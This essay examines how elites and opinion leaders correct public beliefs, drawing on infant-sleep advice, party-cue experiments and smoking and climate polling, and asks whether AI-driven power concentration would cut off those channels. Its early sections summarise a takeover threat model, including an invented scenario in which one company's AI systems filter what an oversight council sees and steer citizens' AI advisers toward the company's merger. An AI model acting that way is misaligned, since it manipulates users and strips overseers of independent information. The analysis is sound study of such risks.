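# Whether AI-driven power concentration would break the elite channels societies use to correct beliefs

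## How societies correct beliefs through elites, and why AI might change it

Most people have no time to examine contested questions for themselves, so they take their view of a tax or a vaccine largely from people they trust, such as a doctor, a party leader or a well-read friend. When that view is mistaken, it often changes because the trusted people change their minds and others follow. This system depends on evidence and criticism reaching the people at the top. Some researchers worry that advanced AI could let a very small group make the important decisions. If that happened, the group might not keep hearing the arguments that could show it to be wrong.

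Advice on how babies should sleep is a well-documented example of this system. From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many childcare books told parents to lay babies on their fronts. In *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome*, Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) examined 83 books and pamphlets and found the sharpest change in Benjamin Spock's *Baby and Child Care*. The 1955 edition recommended laying babies on their backs, and the 1956 edition recommended laying them on their fronts. Spock explained in 1958 that a baby lying on its back was more likely to choke on vomit, but nobody had tested this theory. By 1970, researchers had published two studies comparing babies who died suddenly and without explanation with babies who lived. Together, the studies showed that the odds of such a death were about three times as high for front sleepers as for back sleepers. But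 nobody combined the results at the time, and the next studies of sleeping position did not appear until 1986.

Experts then reversed their advice. The American Academy of Pediatrics began recommending the side or back in 1992, and a public campaign called "Back to Sleep" followed in 1994. *Factors associated with the transition to nonprone sleep positions of infants* (Willinger, Hoffman and Wu, 1998) found that front sleeping in the United States fell by 66% between 1992 and 1996. According to Willinger, Ko and Hoffman (2000), doctors at routine check-ups, nursery staff and the media all contributed to the shift to back sleeping. In many countries sudden infant deaths fell by 50–70%. Gilbert and colleagues estimate that a proper review of the evidence from 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 in Europe, the United States and Australasia. Few of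 the parents can have read a study. They had put babies to sleep on their fronts because doctors recommended it, and they changed because doctors changed their advice.

### Cues, channels and three links

The *elite* are people whose decisions or public positions carry unusual weight, such as political leaders, senior officials, leading experts, editors and heads of large firms. An *opinion leader* is anyone others turn to for a view on a subject, so a neighbour can be one. The *two-step flow* is the hypothesis that ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to everybody else. An *elite cue* is a signal of where a trusted leader or party stands, which people use to form their own view.

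Denmark offers a clear example of a party cue influencing voters. The public deficit had been growing since the financial crisis, but the centre-right government did not treat it as a problem until May 2010, when it launched a package of spending cuts and began calling the deficit the main problem to fight. Bisgaard (2016), in *Perceiving the Unobservable*, interviewed a panel of voters in five rounds. Government supporters had worried less about the deficit than opposition supporters did, but the gap closed after the government changed its message. Opposition supporters rejected the new message, as Bisgaard and Slothuus (2018) report in *Partisan Elites as Culprits?*. Some of this may have been *position adoption*, taking on a leader's view because the leader holds it, but the government also gave reasons, and the survey cannot fully separate the two. *Party over Pocketbook*, a later article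 on party cues, describes a worry among political scientists that people may follow their party even against their own interests or values. This makes party cues an unreliable way to correct beliefs, because they can spread mistakes as easily as corrections.

A *correction channel* is a route by which evidence or criticism reaches people able to change a mistaken belief or policy. A channel that runs through an elite works in three steps. First, some members of the elite must encounter *outside reasoning*, which is evidence and argument from people who neither belong to the deciding group nor depend on its favour. Second, those members must persuade some of the others. Third, the public must hear the new position and trust its source enough to adopt it.

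Any of these can fail while the others work. A 1966 childcare manual called front sleeping an American fashion and warned of suffocation, but this published dissent did not persuade the experts. In 1998, years after the experts had changed their minds, American parents still put about a fifth of babies to sleep on their fronts. In Denmark, the message did not cross party lines. An *insulated elite* is one that outside reasoning no longer reaches or no longer persuades, and it is dangerous when the public still follows it faithfully.

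### How AI might concentrate power

*AI-driven power concentration* means a small group gaining control over important decisions because it controls advanced AI. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, set out the case in *Extreme power concentration* (2025), written for 80,000 Hours, a group that advises people on which problems to work on.

Hadshar starts from the point that large projects need many workers, and their leaders have to convince those workers that the work is good or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. AI systems could do the work without anyone having to be convinced. The Manhattan Project is a slightly awkward example because secrecy kept most of its workers from knowing what they were building, and needing many workers is a weaker check on a leader than needing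 their informed agreement. Still, human staff can object, resign or talk to a reporter, and a leader who replaces them with software loses those warnings.

Access to AI matters too. AI companies already use some models without releasing them to the public, and Hadshar thinks access to the best ones could become very limited if they grow more dangerous or competition weakens. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar added that money would buy understanding much faster than it does now, because a rich organisation could set millions of AI copies to work on a question while everyone else had weaker models. An outsider who thought the group was mistaken would have worse tools for making the case, which would give the group a respectable-sounding excuse not to listen.

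AI could also let a few companies control information. Hadshar's profile includes an invented scenario in which a company called Apex AI gains an early lead and supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers for a council that oversees all American AI development. Eventually the systems of Apex and one other company draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and determine what other members see. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers about a merger that Apex wants hear a persuasive case for it, since those advisers are mostly weaker versions of the same two companies' models. No one in the scenario has to ban debate, because all the material the council debates has come through the systems of the companies it should be checking.

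Qureshi asked why the many rich and influential people who would lose by such an outcome would not stop it. Hadshar answered that wars and unemployment may take up their attention, that they may be unable to see who has the best models or what deals the largest players are striking, and that some of them will be bought off. Hadshar also suspects that narrower groups such as journalists and judges are more important checks than the public as a whole, so it matters a good deal what those groups use to sort their information. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, a short note that deliberately argues only one side, adds that control of information has played a large part in past coups and democratic decline. It also concedes that a strong enough executive could present the public with a done deal, however well people understood it.

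### Do leaders listen because they need people?

Much of this worry rests on the claim, made most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025), that states serve people largely because they depend on them for labour, taxes and military service. A government that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has reason to build schools and extend political rights, and it can collect taxes only if most people pay without being forced. Dictatorships also need people, at least to staff the police, and police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. If AI did the work, generated the revenue and ran the security forces, elections might continue, but governments would be under much less pressure to heed them.

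The main evidence is the *rentier state*, which gets more of its revenue from a source like oil than from taxing its citizens and tends to be less answerable to them. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI, draws the same comparison. Norway, which is rich in oil and solidly democratic, is the standard counterexample. Hadshar offers two explanations. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong when the oil money came, which would be encouraging for today's democracies. Or it may depend less on oil than other rentier states do. Hadshar puts oil at roughly 30% of Norway's revenue, against 70% for the Gulf states and 90% for Equatorial Guinea, and expects AI eventually to supply practically all of a state's revenue. These few countries are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

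Qureshi also pointed out that retired and unemployed people vote in wealthy democracies even though nobody needs their labour. Hadshar agreed that people hold political power partly for reasons of principle, but did not want to rely on those principles, because only a minority of people live in democracies and AI-written material may change values quickly.

The labour claim applies mainly to grievances. A ruler who needs people's labour has a reason to find out what they will put up with, but many errors never become grievances. Parents did not protest the advice on infant sleep, because they believed it. Researchers and doctors with the data and the standing to disagree corrected it. Leaders' dependence on ordinary workers does little to protect such experts. Their dependence on the experts themselves does more, but AI could weaken that too.

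### Would a small group question itself?

Hadshar argues that where power is spread out, at least some people will probably think hard about what they value and what they owe to others, and their disagreements and experiments will prompt more people to do the same. If power were concentrated, a tiny group might impose its present worldview without ever questioning it, as if the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy. Hadshar marks this argument "maybe" and concedes that if the people in charge happened to care about working out what is right, they might reflect more than the world otherwise would, although from a narrow range of experience.

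The concession deserves some weight, because most societies set aside little time for moral reflection and a group with excellent AI might set aside a lot. But this would depend entirely on the group wanting to reflect, since nobody outside could make it. Moral mistakes are also harder to catch than factual ones. Bad advice about sleep eventually shows up in death rates, but a mistake about whose interests count may not show up in any figure the group collects.

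Power may also stay distributed, and Hadshar gives several reasons why:

- AI may hit a low ceiling in the abilities that matter most, such as persuasion or AI research.
- The loop in which AI systems build better AI systems may prove weak, so that no developer keeps a large lead.
- Regulation may spread the gains, and voters, the press and other holders of power will fight for their position if they can tell what is going on.
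- Fear that AI systems do not reliably pursue their users' goals may put people off using them to seize power.

Hadshar adds that competition may keep strong models in many hands, and expects AI to make finding the truth easier for everybody. The hope about voters and the press is the shakiest of these, because filtered information would keep them from seeing what is going on. A weak feedback loop or lasting competition would help even if the public noticed nothing. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, treats a future in which AI concentrates the economy and breaks democratic institutions as a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would have very bad consequences. Hadshar calls extreme concentration far from guaranteed but probable enough to be very concerning.

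### Ten circles and one adviser

A small calculation with invented numbers gives a feel for what is at stake in having many separate groups. Take ten circles of people, perhaps a ministry, an opposition party, some universities and some newspapers, each with a 20% chance of spotting a particular error, and suppose they work independently. Each misses the error with probability 0.8, so all ten miss it with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%. The chance that at least one spots it is

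1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 89%.

The chance is 20% with a single circle, and it is still 20% with ten circles if they all rely on one AI and share its blind spot, because they then succeed or fail together.

Real circles are never fully independent (paediatricians in the 1960s read one another's books), so ten of them would catch fewer than 89% of errors. A shared AI that caught 89% by itself would match ten independent circles, and a very capable system might manage that for ordinary mistakes. The problem would be errors it systematically misses, such as those that favour the company that built it. More circles also raise more false alarms. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound belief, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

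The biggest omission is that spotting an error does not correct it. In 1944 a New York pathologist named Abramson noticed that two-thirds of the infants recorded as having suffocated lay face down. A health campaign against front sleeping followed, but it soon faded after a paediatrician, Woolley, rejected the idea based on experiments with blankets. A decade later the books began to recommend front sleeping. The chance of correcting an error is the 89% chance that at least one circle spots it, multiplied by the chance that this circle persuades the rest of the elite and the public then follows. If that second chance is one in four, ten circles correct the error about 22% of the time. A single all-powerful group that acted on everything it spotted would correct it 20% of the time, and probably faster. So the advantage of dispersed power depends heavily on how well elites persuade one another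 and how readily the public follows when they change course.

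## Opinion leaders and elite cues: from the Decatur study to legislators' letters

In 1940 Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet went to Erie County, Ohio, to find out how newspapers and radio changed votes in a presidential election. They interviewed a panel of 600 people about once a month from May to November, and three comparison groups of 600 less often, to check whether the repeated interviews were changing people's minds. In *The People's Choice* (1944) they reported that the campaign had converted few people. Just over half the panel kept the choice they had made in May, and only about 8% switched parties. People who decided late often mentioned a conversation as the reason.

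The team identified opinion leaders by asking people whether they had recently tried to convince anyone of a political idea, and whether anyone had recently asked for their advice on a political question. About a fifth of the panel answered yes to at least one question. These people came from every occupation, from labourers to professionals, and followed the campaign in the papers and on the radio more closely than others did. The researchers based the idea of the two-step flow on these findings.

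The evidence for the second step was weak because it relied on people's own claims that they gave political advice, and the interviewers never spoke to those who supposedly received it. Lazarsfeld came to see this reliance on self-reports as a serious mistake, according to New World Encyclopedia's *Paul Lazarsfeld*. The study also covered only one Ohio county in 1940, and Lowery and De Fleur warn in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research* against treating its findings as general laws of communication.

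Elihu Katz and Lazarsfeld tried to do better in Decatur, Illinois, where interviewers questioned more than 700 women aged 16 and over in the summer of 1945. They asked each woman whether she had recently changed her mind about household shopping, fashion, films or public affairs, and who had influenced her. Then they looked for the people the women had named. They found only some of them, but most of those confirmed the conversation.

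*Personal Influence* (1955), the book that came out of this work, again found opinion leaders in every social class, though few women led on every subject. Women mostly took shopping advice from people of their own social standing, and much of it came from experienced wives with large families. Young single women led in fashion and films. Public affairs was a partial exception, because better-off and better-educated women led more often and many women named a husband or father as the person who had influenced them.

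Most of these opinion leaders did not belong to an elite. When experts change their minds, the new view may have to pass through thousands of such people before it reaches everyone else, which adds a stage to the last step of a correction channel.

### Chains, loops and easily influenced people

Katz reviewed the follow-up research in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged the hypothesis "largely corroborated and considerably refined". Among later critics, Deutschmann and Danielson found in *Diffusion of Knowledge of the Major News Story* (1960) that most people had learned of big events, such as President Eisenhower's stroke, directly from the media. Opinion leaders might still help people interpret the news, even if most people did not first hear it from them.

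The Decatur results had a similar problem, because 58% of the women's changes of opinion on public affairs involved no personal contact that they could remember. Gitlin's *Media Sociology* attacked the whole tradition for looking only at specific, short-term changes in individuals and then concluding that the media mattered little. A newspaper that keeps a subject out of its pages for ten years changes no one's mind in a given month, so a survey like Decatur's would miss its influence.

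Influence also runs in both directions between leaders and followers, and over more than two steps. Watts and Dodds (2007) point out in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* that earlier surveys had shown both groups get their ideas from a mixture of media and other people. They cite a study of personal recommendations in which 90% of the chains had more than one step and 38% involved at least four people.

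Watts and Dodds then asked whether unusually influential people are needed at all for an opinion to spread. They simulated populations of 10,000, in which each person chooses between an old option and a new one by a threshold rule:

adopt the new option if *b* ≥ *φ*, and otherwise keep the old one.

Here *b* is the share of a person's influencers who have already switched, and *φ* is that person's threshold. Suppose everybody's threshold is 0.18, the average in one of their main simulations. Someone with five influencers switches as soon as one of them does, because 1/5 is more than 0.18. Someone with six needs two, because 1/6 is slightly less. The simulation starts with a single person switching. If enough of the people who switch after one influencer does are connected to one another, the change can spread through the population. Otherwise it dies out within a step or two.

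In the model, "influentials" were the most influential 10% of people. When the average person influenced three others, an influential influenced about six, yet the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than average. Under most conditions, either almost anybody could start a large cascade or nobody could. In its early stages, a large cascade spread through easily influenced people influencing other easily influenced people. Part of the reason is that many people also influence the influentials in the basic model, which makes them harder to persuade.

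Giving a few people far more influence changed this result only in some cases. The most influential person reached 119 others instead of 12. In networks so sparse that large cascades were only just possible, influentials started cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as the average person did. But large cascades were less successful overall, because the people most likely to switch early had less influence. Dividing the population into groups, like those in real social networks, made influentials less important, if anything.

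Watts and Dodds describe their models as neither realistic nor exhaustive, and a simulation cannot establish how often real opinion behaves this way. They also deliberately leave out public figures, because a television host or party leader reaches people through the media rather than personal contact. Their results are a good reason to doubt that changing minds depends on finding a few influential neighbours, but they have much less bearing on what happens when a health ministry or governing party changes its advice.

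### Gossips, elders and celebrities

Experiments in Indian villages suggest which neighbours spread news. Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, told three to five households in each of 213 villages about a free phone call that gave callers a chance to win a mobile phone and guaranteed them at least some cash. They chose households at random in a third of the villages, respected elders in another third, and people whom other villagers had named as good at spreading information in the rest. Villages with randomly chosen households produced 8.1 calls on average, those with elders 6.9 and those with nominated "gossips" 11.7.

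The measure behind this experiment is *diffusion centrality*, the expected number of times that people hear a piece of news which starts with a given person. If *g* is the table of who can tell whom, *q* the chance that someone passes the news to a given contact in each round, and *T* the number of rounds, then

diffusion centrality = [*qg* + (*qg*)² + … + (*qg*)^*T*] · **1**,

where multiplying by **1** adds up the hearings across everybody in the village. Take two rounds and a *q* of one half. A woman with six friends who have nobody further to tell can expect 6 × ½ = 3 hearings. A woman with three friends, each of whom can tell four more people, can expect 3 × ½ + 12 × ¼ = 4.5. Villagers do not have to know the network to spot the second woman. Banerjee and colleagues prove that someone who simply counts how often news comes from each person will eventually rank everybody correctly.

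Authority may still matter when people need to trust the messenger, even though the elders did poorly. Their news was about a free call with a guaranteed prize, which the experimenters chose so that trust would not be needed. Vaccination is different, because a parent may know about the clinic and still hesitate. For an immunisation trial in the Indian state of Haryana, *Selecting the Most Effective Nudge* (2021), researchers therefore asked households in some villages who was good at spreading information, and in others who was both good at it and trusted. The people they named became ambassadors for vaccination. The most effective package raised immunisations by 44%, but it combined well-connected ambassadors with text-message reminders and rewards for parents, so the increase cannot be attributed to the ambassadors alone.

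A Twitter campaign in Indonesia separated the effect of a famous name from the effect of a large audience. Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2019) recruited 46 celebrities and organisations, with 7.8 million followers between them, for *When Celebrities Speak*. Each let the researchers send up to 33 messages promoting immunisation from their account in 2015 and 2016. The researchers randomised whether each message was an original tweet by the celebrity or a retweet of an ordinary user.

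The design relied on how Twitter displayed forwarded messages. Users could see who had written a message and who had last forwarded it, but nobody in between. Suppose a singer forwards a message from an unknown user, and a fan of the singer forwards it again. The fan's followers see the unknown user's name and the fan's, but not the singer's. If the singer wrote the message, they see the singer's name. Alatas and colleagues compared the two cases and found that messages got 70% more likes and retweets when the name was visible.

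Messages that celebrities forwarded got about 50% fewer retweets when they cited a source for their claim. Alatas and colleagues suggest that a sourced claim may look like old news. Whatever the reason, the result is discouraging, because evidence may not spread with the conclusion it supports, and people may hear that a trusted figure has changed position without hearing why.

The effects away from Twitter were weaker. The researchers telephoned a sample of followers after half the celebrities had tweeted and before the other half began. Seeing about 15 more campaign messages in a month raised the share who knew that the vaccines were made in Indonesia by 12%, from a base of 58%. Where the vaccines were made mattered to many Muslim parents because domestic vaccines were known to be halal. Knowledge of three other facts did not improve. People who saw more of the campaign were more likely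 to report that neighbours, friends and relatives had immunised their children, but the researchers detected no effect on respondents' own decisions. Few respondents would have had a child due for vaccination in those months, so the researchers could have missed even a substantial effect.

### Eight legislators and their letters

A politician's speech, like a celebrity's message, usually contains both a name and some reason, so the Danish survey could not fully separate persuasion from position adoption. Broockman and Butler (2017) tried to separate the two in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, working with eight serving Democratic legislators in one Midwestern state.

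Broockman and Butler began by listing issues on which each legislator was taking a side, and used small opinion polls to choose the four on which local voters were least likely to agree with the legislator. They then surveyed registered voters in the district by telephone about their views on those issues and of the legislator. They dropped the few who already agreed with the legislator on all four issues and randomly assigned which letter, if any, each of the others received. Each letter included only positions the voter did not already share. The letters went out on official letterhead from the state capitol. About a week later, interviewers called the voters again for what looked like an unrelated survey.

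The first study, in 2013, involved one legislator and 1,146 voters. Half were assigned to get a letter stating the legislator's positions with short arguments, and half got nothing. Interviewers later reached 395 of the voters. Those who had been sent a letter were 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the legislator on the issue it covered, and about 6 points less likely to disagree. On a scale where 0 is disagreement, 0.5 is undecided and 1 is agreement, they averaged 0.063 higher than those sent nothing.

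These voters might still have been responding to the short arguments. So in 2014 the other seven legislators sent three kinds of letter, covering 17 issues in total. The first described the legislator's work and took no position. The second stated a position with almost no reason for it. For instance, a legislator who wanted a state-run retirement plan wrote little more than that it would have a positive impact on many residents. The third and longest gave real arguments: the state's existing pension fund for government workers was solvent, other states copied it, and fewer than half of Americans had any retirement savings.

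The long arguments made no detectable difference. Compared with the letter that took no position, the minimal letter moved voters 0.039 towards the legislator, and the long letter moved them 0.022. Only the first figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the minimal and long letters could easily be due to chance, so there is no reason to think that arguments put people off. But the experiment was too imprecise to show that arguments are useless. If the three groups were of similar size, the results would still be consistent with long arguments adding about a third to the minimal letter's effect.

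The minimal letter raised agreement by 4.5 points and cut disagreement by 7.1, which works out to 0.058 on the scale that Broockman and Butler describe, but the published effect is 0.039. The long letter's figures are off by the same proportion, so the most likely explanation is a difference in coding. The discrepancy does not affect the comparison between the letters, but at 0.058 the minimal letter's effect would be close to the 0.063 of the first study.

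The averages also include many people who did not learn the legislator's position from the letter. In the second study, voters who had been sent a position were only 11 to 14 points more likely to identify it afterwards than voters who had not. If only people who learned the position changed their own view, roughly a quarter to two-fifths of them changed it to match the legislator's. This estimate is rough and the figures are noisy, but it suggests that the small overall effect came from a fairly strong response among a minority of recipients.

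Voters did not punish the legislators for disagreeing with them. In the second study, people whose letter took a position they had opposed approved of their legislator no less than those whose letter took no position, and Broockman and Butler could rule out a drop of more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The legislators were surprised by how much they had changed people's opinions. Politicians mostly hear from constituents with strong views, which may lead them to overestimate how firmly everyone else holds theirs.

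The limits are considerable:

- All eight legislators were Democrats from one state, and the letters did not mention a party.
- Interviewers reached only 33% of the original respondents in the first study and 41% in the second, and the people they reached were somewhat older. The groups still looked alike in their earlier opinions, which makes it less likely that the dropouts distorted the comparison.
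- The follow-up came after a week, so the effect may have faded soon afterwards.
- No opponent wrote back. In most real disputes a voter would also hear from the other side.

Only 20% of the voters whose letter took no position had heard of their legislator, and Broockman and Butler expected this unfamiliarity to make deference less likely. If voters follow a near-stranger on official letterhead, they may follow a trusted leader further. But people who barely know a politician also have few reasons to distrust one, so unfamiliarity may instead have made deference more likely.

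Following a politician can be reasonable. A voter may assume that a legislator who works on pensions knows more about them and adopt the legislator's position for that reason, but the voter cannot tell when the legislator is wrong.

Live conversation seems to move people further than letters do. For *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion* (2015), Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues arranged 19 online meetings in 2006 between 12 members of Congress and groups of about 20 constituents. They randomly invited some of the people who were willing to attend. Everyone received the same background reading on immigration, but only those invited could question their representative for 35 minutes. Attending moved people 0.144 on a 0–1 scale towards the representative's view on whether undocumented immigrants should have a path to citizenship. On the number of legal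 immigrants, which the meetings barely touched, the shift was 0.033 and could have been due to chance.

Participants changed their opinions on the subject under discussion rather than adopting all of their representative's views, and members of the other party moved as well. These results are more consistent with persuasion than those from the letters, although the experiment cannot separate the effect of good reasons from that of a pleasant manner. Attending also raised trust in the representative by 0.118 on a similar scale. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to spend an hour on immigration policy, so the effect would probably be smaller on a less willing public.

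### What happens when people know the policy

Party labels are reputed to be far more powerful than a letter from a little-known legislator. Much of that reputation comes from Cohen (2003), who reported in *Party Over Policy* that liberal students would support a harsh welfare policy, and conservative students a generous one, if their own party backed it. Bullock (2011) doubted that this was the usual pattern. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock gave people news-style reports on a health-care proposal, varying both its content and the party that supported it. Once people had a reasonable description of the policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the party labels did, and the labels did not stop them thinking about the policy. Bullock added that people seldom have this much information, so the result is less reassuring about how voters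 normally form their views.

Real news is a harder test of party cues, because an article often mentions a party's position in passing, among many other details. In *The effect of real-news party cues*, Skytte (2025) showed 12,177 Americans published articles about political proposals, using 70 articles in versions with and without the party cues. The cues had mostly modest effects on readers' opinions of the proposals. Experiments that pair a one-line policy with a bold party label have therefore probably overstated how strongly people respond to cues in ordinary news reports, though their results may still apply to voters who see only a headline.

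If cues are weaker when people have more to go on, it might be because they know more or because they think harder. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, tested both explanations in two large experiments. Policy information weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself did not. This makes sense, since a person who knows only which party supports a proposal has little information to reason from, however hard they think. So urging people to think for themselves is unlikely to achieve much unless they also get some facts.

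There is some doubt about how people use the facts. *Policy over party*, the NOMIS Foundation's summary of the work, notes that some voters may use the details to judge a policy on its merits, while others may be looking for further hints about what people like them are supposed to believe. For example, learning that a bill cuts taxes on business gives voters a fairly good clue to which party wrote it. The size of the effect also varied by issue.

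These results are compatible with the legislators' letters. Broockman and Butler tested whether a politician's arguments make that politician's position more persuasive, while Tappin and McKay tested whether knowing about a policy makes people rely less on their party. A voter could ignore a legislator's two paragraphs of argument and still disagree with their party after reading a plain description of the bill.

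Other experiments have found more conditions under which people resist party cues. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking* surveyed the same people twice and found that party cues moved them less on issues they already considered important, particularly when the party departed from its usual ideology. Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found in three experiments that supporters were less willing to follow their party if they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. This resistance can protect people only if someone discovers the influence and tells the public.

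### How far people follow

A single cue usually moves a small share of people. The legislators' letters persuaded about one in twenty of the voters who did not already agree, and Skytte's news reports also had modest effects. The public is therefore unlikely to adopt an expert's or party leader's new position within days of its announcement.

Real corrections rarely depend on a single cue, though. American parents heard the new advice on infant sleep from several sources at once. Repetition from different people also seems to matter on a smaller scale. In the Indonesian campaign, users were twice as likely to pass a message on after seeing it from two sources as from one, and about two and a half times as likely after three, with little gain beyond that. The sleep advice also had advantages that most political messages lack. It came with a simple reason, was easy for parents to follow, and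 did not divide people by party the way the Danish message about the deficit did.

How long people stay persuaded is less clear. *Estimating the persistence of party cue influence in a panel survey experiment* describes earlier work in which newspaper opinion pieces still had about half their initial effect a month later. The effect of cues may fade faster, because people who accept a position without considering the reasons for it have fewer reasons to keep it when somebody challenges it. One announcement is therefore unlikely to sustain a change that lasts for decades, such as the turn against smoking.

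The public is fairly good at picking up what elites believe but poor at catching their mistakes. Voters who were persuaded as much by a bare assertion as by a reasoned case would probably have followed a legislator who was wrong about pensions as readily as one who was right. In these experiments, the best protection is knowledge of the policy itself, which most people get from somebody else. A group that controlled this information could, without lying, make its own cues more powerful just by leaving out the policy's details.

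## Smoking, climate change and same-sex marriage: how three American beliefs changed

Experiments with letters and news reports measure the effect of a cue within days or weeks. Some of the most important changes of belief take decades, and the main evidence for them is polls that repeat the same question over many years. Pollsters have asked Americans about smoking since the 1940s, same-sex marriage since 1996 and the cause of global warming since 2001. Experts led the change on smoking. On climate change, party leaders probably kept many voters from accepting what scientists had found. On marriage, most national politicians changed their position only after much of the public had.

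### Smoking: nearly everyone heard, but fewer believed

In 1950 medical journals published several studies linking smoking to lung cancer. *North American Public Opinion on Health and Smoking* (Duch, Tedin and Williams, 2018) collects seven decades of polls on the subject, many by the polling company Gallup. By June 1954, 90% of Americans had heard or read that smoking might cause lung cancer, but only 39% thought it was one of the causes. In 1957 the American Cancer Society released a report on smoking, and 77% of the public heard about it, with smokers slightly more likely than others to have done so. Yet 50% of Americans believed in the link that summer, and only 53% did in July 1963.

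In 1949, 60% of Americans already called smoking harmful, although Gallup later noted that they seem to have had a milder harm in mind than people do today. The cigarette companies fought the much more serious charge that smoking caused cancer. According to CSTS's *Blowing Smoke*, a history from a tobacco research centre at the University of Alabama, the six major American manufacturers created the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, which offered well-paid work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence. Politicians did little to settle the matter. *Smoking, Public Policy, and Public Opinion* notes that Presidents Roosevelt, Eisenhower and Johnson all smoked, and that there were few tobacco controls in the 1950s. Polls can't be used to measure how much the industry's campaign slowed the change in belief, because nobody knows what Americans would have believed without it.

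In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief spokesman on public health, published an expert committee's report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The government had let the tobacco industry veto candidates for the committee, so the companies could not easily call it biased. In the table below, the belief figures come from Duch and colleagues and the smoking rates come from Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026).

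| Date | Thought smoking was a cause of lung cancer | Had smoked in the past week |
|---|---|---|
| June 1954 | 39% | 45% |
| June 1957 | 50% | 42% |
| July 1963 | 53% | – |
| March 1964 | 62% | – |
| July 1969 | 67% | 40% |
| April 1972 | 71% | 43% |
| August 1977 | 81% | 38% |
| July 1990 | 94% | 27% |
| September 1999 | 92% | 23% |
| July 2026 | – | 11% |

Belief rose by nine points in the eight months around the report. Some of that rise could be noise, since belief had risen from 44% to 55% on the same question between 1958 and 1959 and then dropped to 50%. But this time belief did not fall back, and no later Gallup poll put it below 67%. The report probably changed minds, though fewer than one in ten Americans changed theirs right away, and belief did not pass 90% in Gallup's polls until about 1990.

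Canada is a rough comparison, because Canadians followed much the same news under a different government. Belief there was 54% in 1963, almost the same as in the United States, but only 58% in 1971, when the American figure was 71%. This may mean that the American government's campaign mattered. However, a Canadian government survey that worded the question differently found 70% in 1972, so wording could explain part of the gap.

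Between 1954 and 1972, belief that smoking was dangerous rose by 32 points, but the smoking rate hardly changed. Blizzard (2004), in *U.S. Smoking Habits Have Come a Long Way, Baby*, notes that the long decline in smoking began soon after cigarette advertising on radio and television ended in 1971, and suggests that limits on marketing and on smoking in public may have achieved more than education. The decline has continued. Stobbe (2026), in *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, reports federal data showing that one adult in 11 smoked in 2025.

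Almost all Americans now believe that cigarettes are harmful. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2024), 79% called them very harmful and another 18% somewhat harmful. The parties differed only a little, with 79% of Republicans and 86% of Democrats answering "very harmful".

### Receiving a message and accepting it

Almost everyone had heard about the cancer link by 1954, so the later growth in belief came from people accepting a claim they already knew. The political scientist John Zaller built a model of public opinion around this distinction in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992):

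chance of opinion change = chance of receiving a message × chance of accepting it once received.

Both chances depend on political awareness, which Zaller measured mainly by how many factual questions about politics a person could answer. People who follow politics closely receive more messages. They are also better at noticing when a message conflicts with their values or comes from the other side, and they have more arguments ready against it. So they accept a smaller share of the unwelcome messages they receive. With invented numbers for one such message:

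- Low awareness: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16
- Middle awareness: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25
- High awareness: 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09

People with a middling level of awareness are the most likely to change their minds, because they pay enough attention to hear the message but too little to have a reply ready. The least aware would mostly accept the message, but few of them hear it, while nearly all of the most aware hear it and reject it. This pattern depends on how many people the message reaches. If 90% of every group heard it, the least aware would change most, because 80% of those who heard it would accept it, or 72% of the whole group (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72).

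When politicians and experts of every kind agree, by contrast, even very attentive people hear no trusted voice against the message and have little reason to resist it. Suppose everyone who receives the message has a 0.8 chance of accepting it. The three groups' chances of changing their minds are then 0.16, 0.40 and 0.72, so attentive people change first and the rest follow more slowly.

Now suppose elites split by party and each side sends its own message. Voters who hear their own side's message accept it with a chance of 0.8, and they accept the other side's with the chances in the list above. The least aware are as likely to take up one message as the other (0.16 each). In the middle group the chances are 0.40 for their own side's message and 0.25 for the other's, and among the most aware they are 0.72 and 0.09. The Democrats and Republicans who follow politics most closely therefore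 end up furthest apart, even though they have heard the most from both sides.

The formula does not depend on whether the message is true, so elites who agree can also spread a mistake, such as the old advice on infant sleep. The model also helps explain why the tobacco companies did not need to prove that cigarettes were safe. If about 90% of people had heard of the link in June 1954 and 39% believed it, roughly 43% of those who had heard of it accepted it. The industry could no longer stop people from hearing the message, but it could still make experts look divided, which gave smokers a reason not to accept it. The tobacco dispute never divided the parties the way climate change later did.

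### Climate change: two parties, two trends

In 2001, 72% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans thought that global warming was due more to human pollution than to natural changes. By March 2026, the figures were 90% and 28%, according to Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* The share of independents had risen from 59% to 65%. Other polls ask the question differently and find lower numbers but a similar gap. In one survey, described by the American science-education group NCSE in *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 75% of Democrats and 21% of Republicans chose human activity as the main cause when "no solid evidence" and "not sure" were also options.

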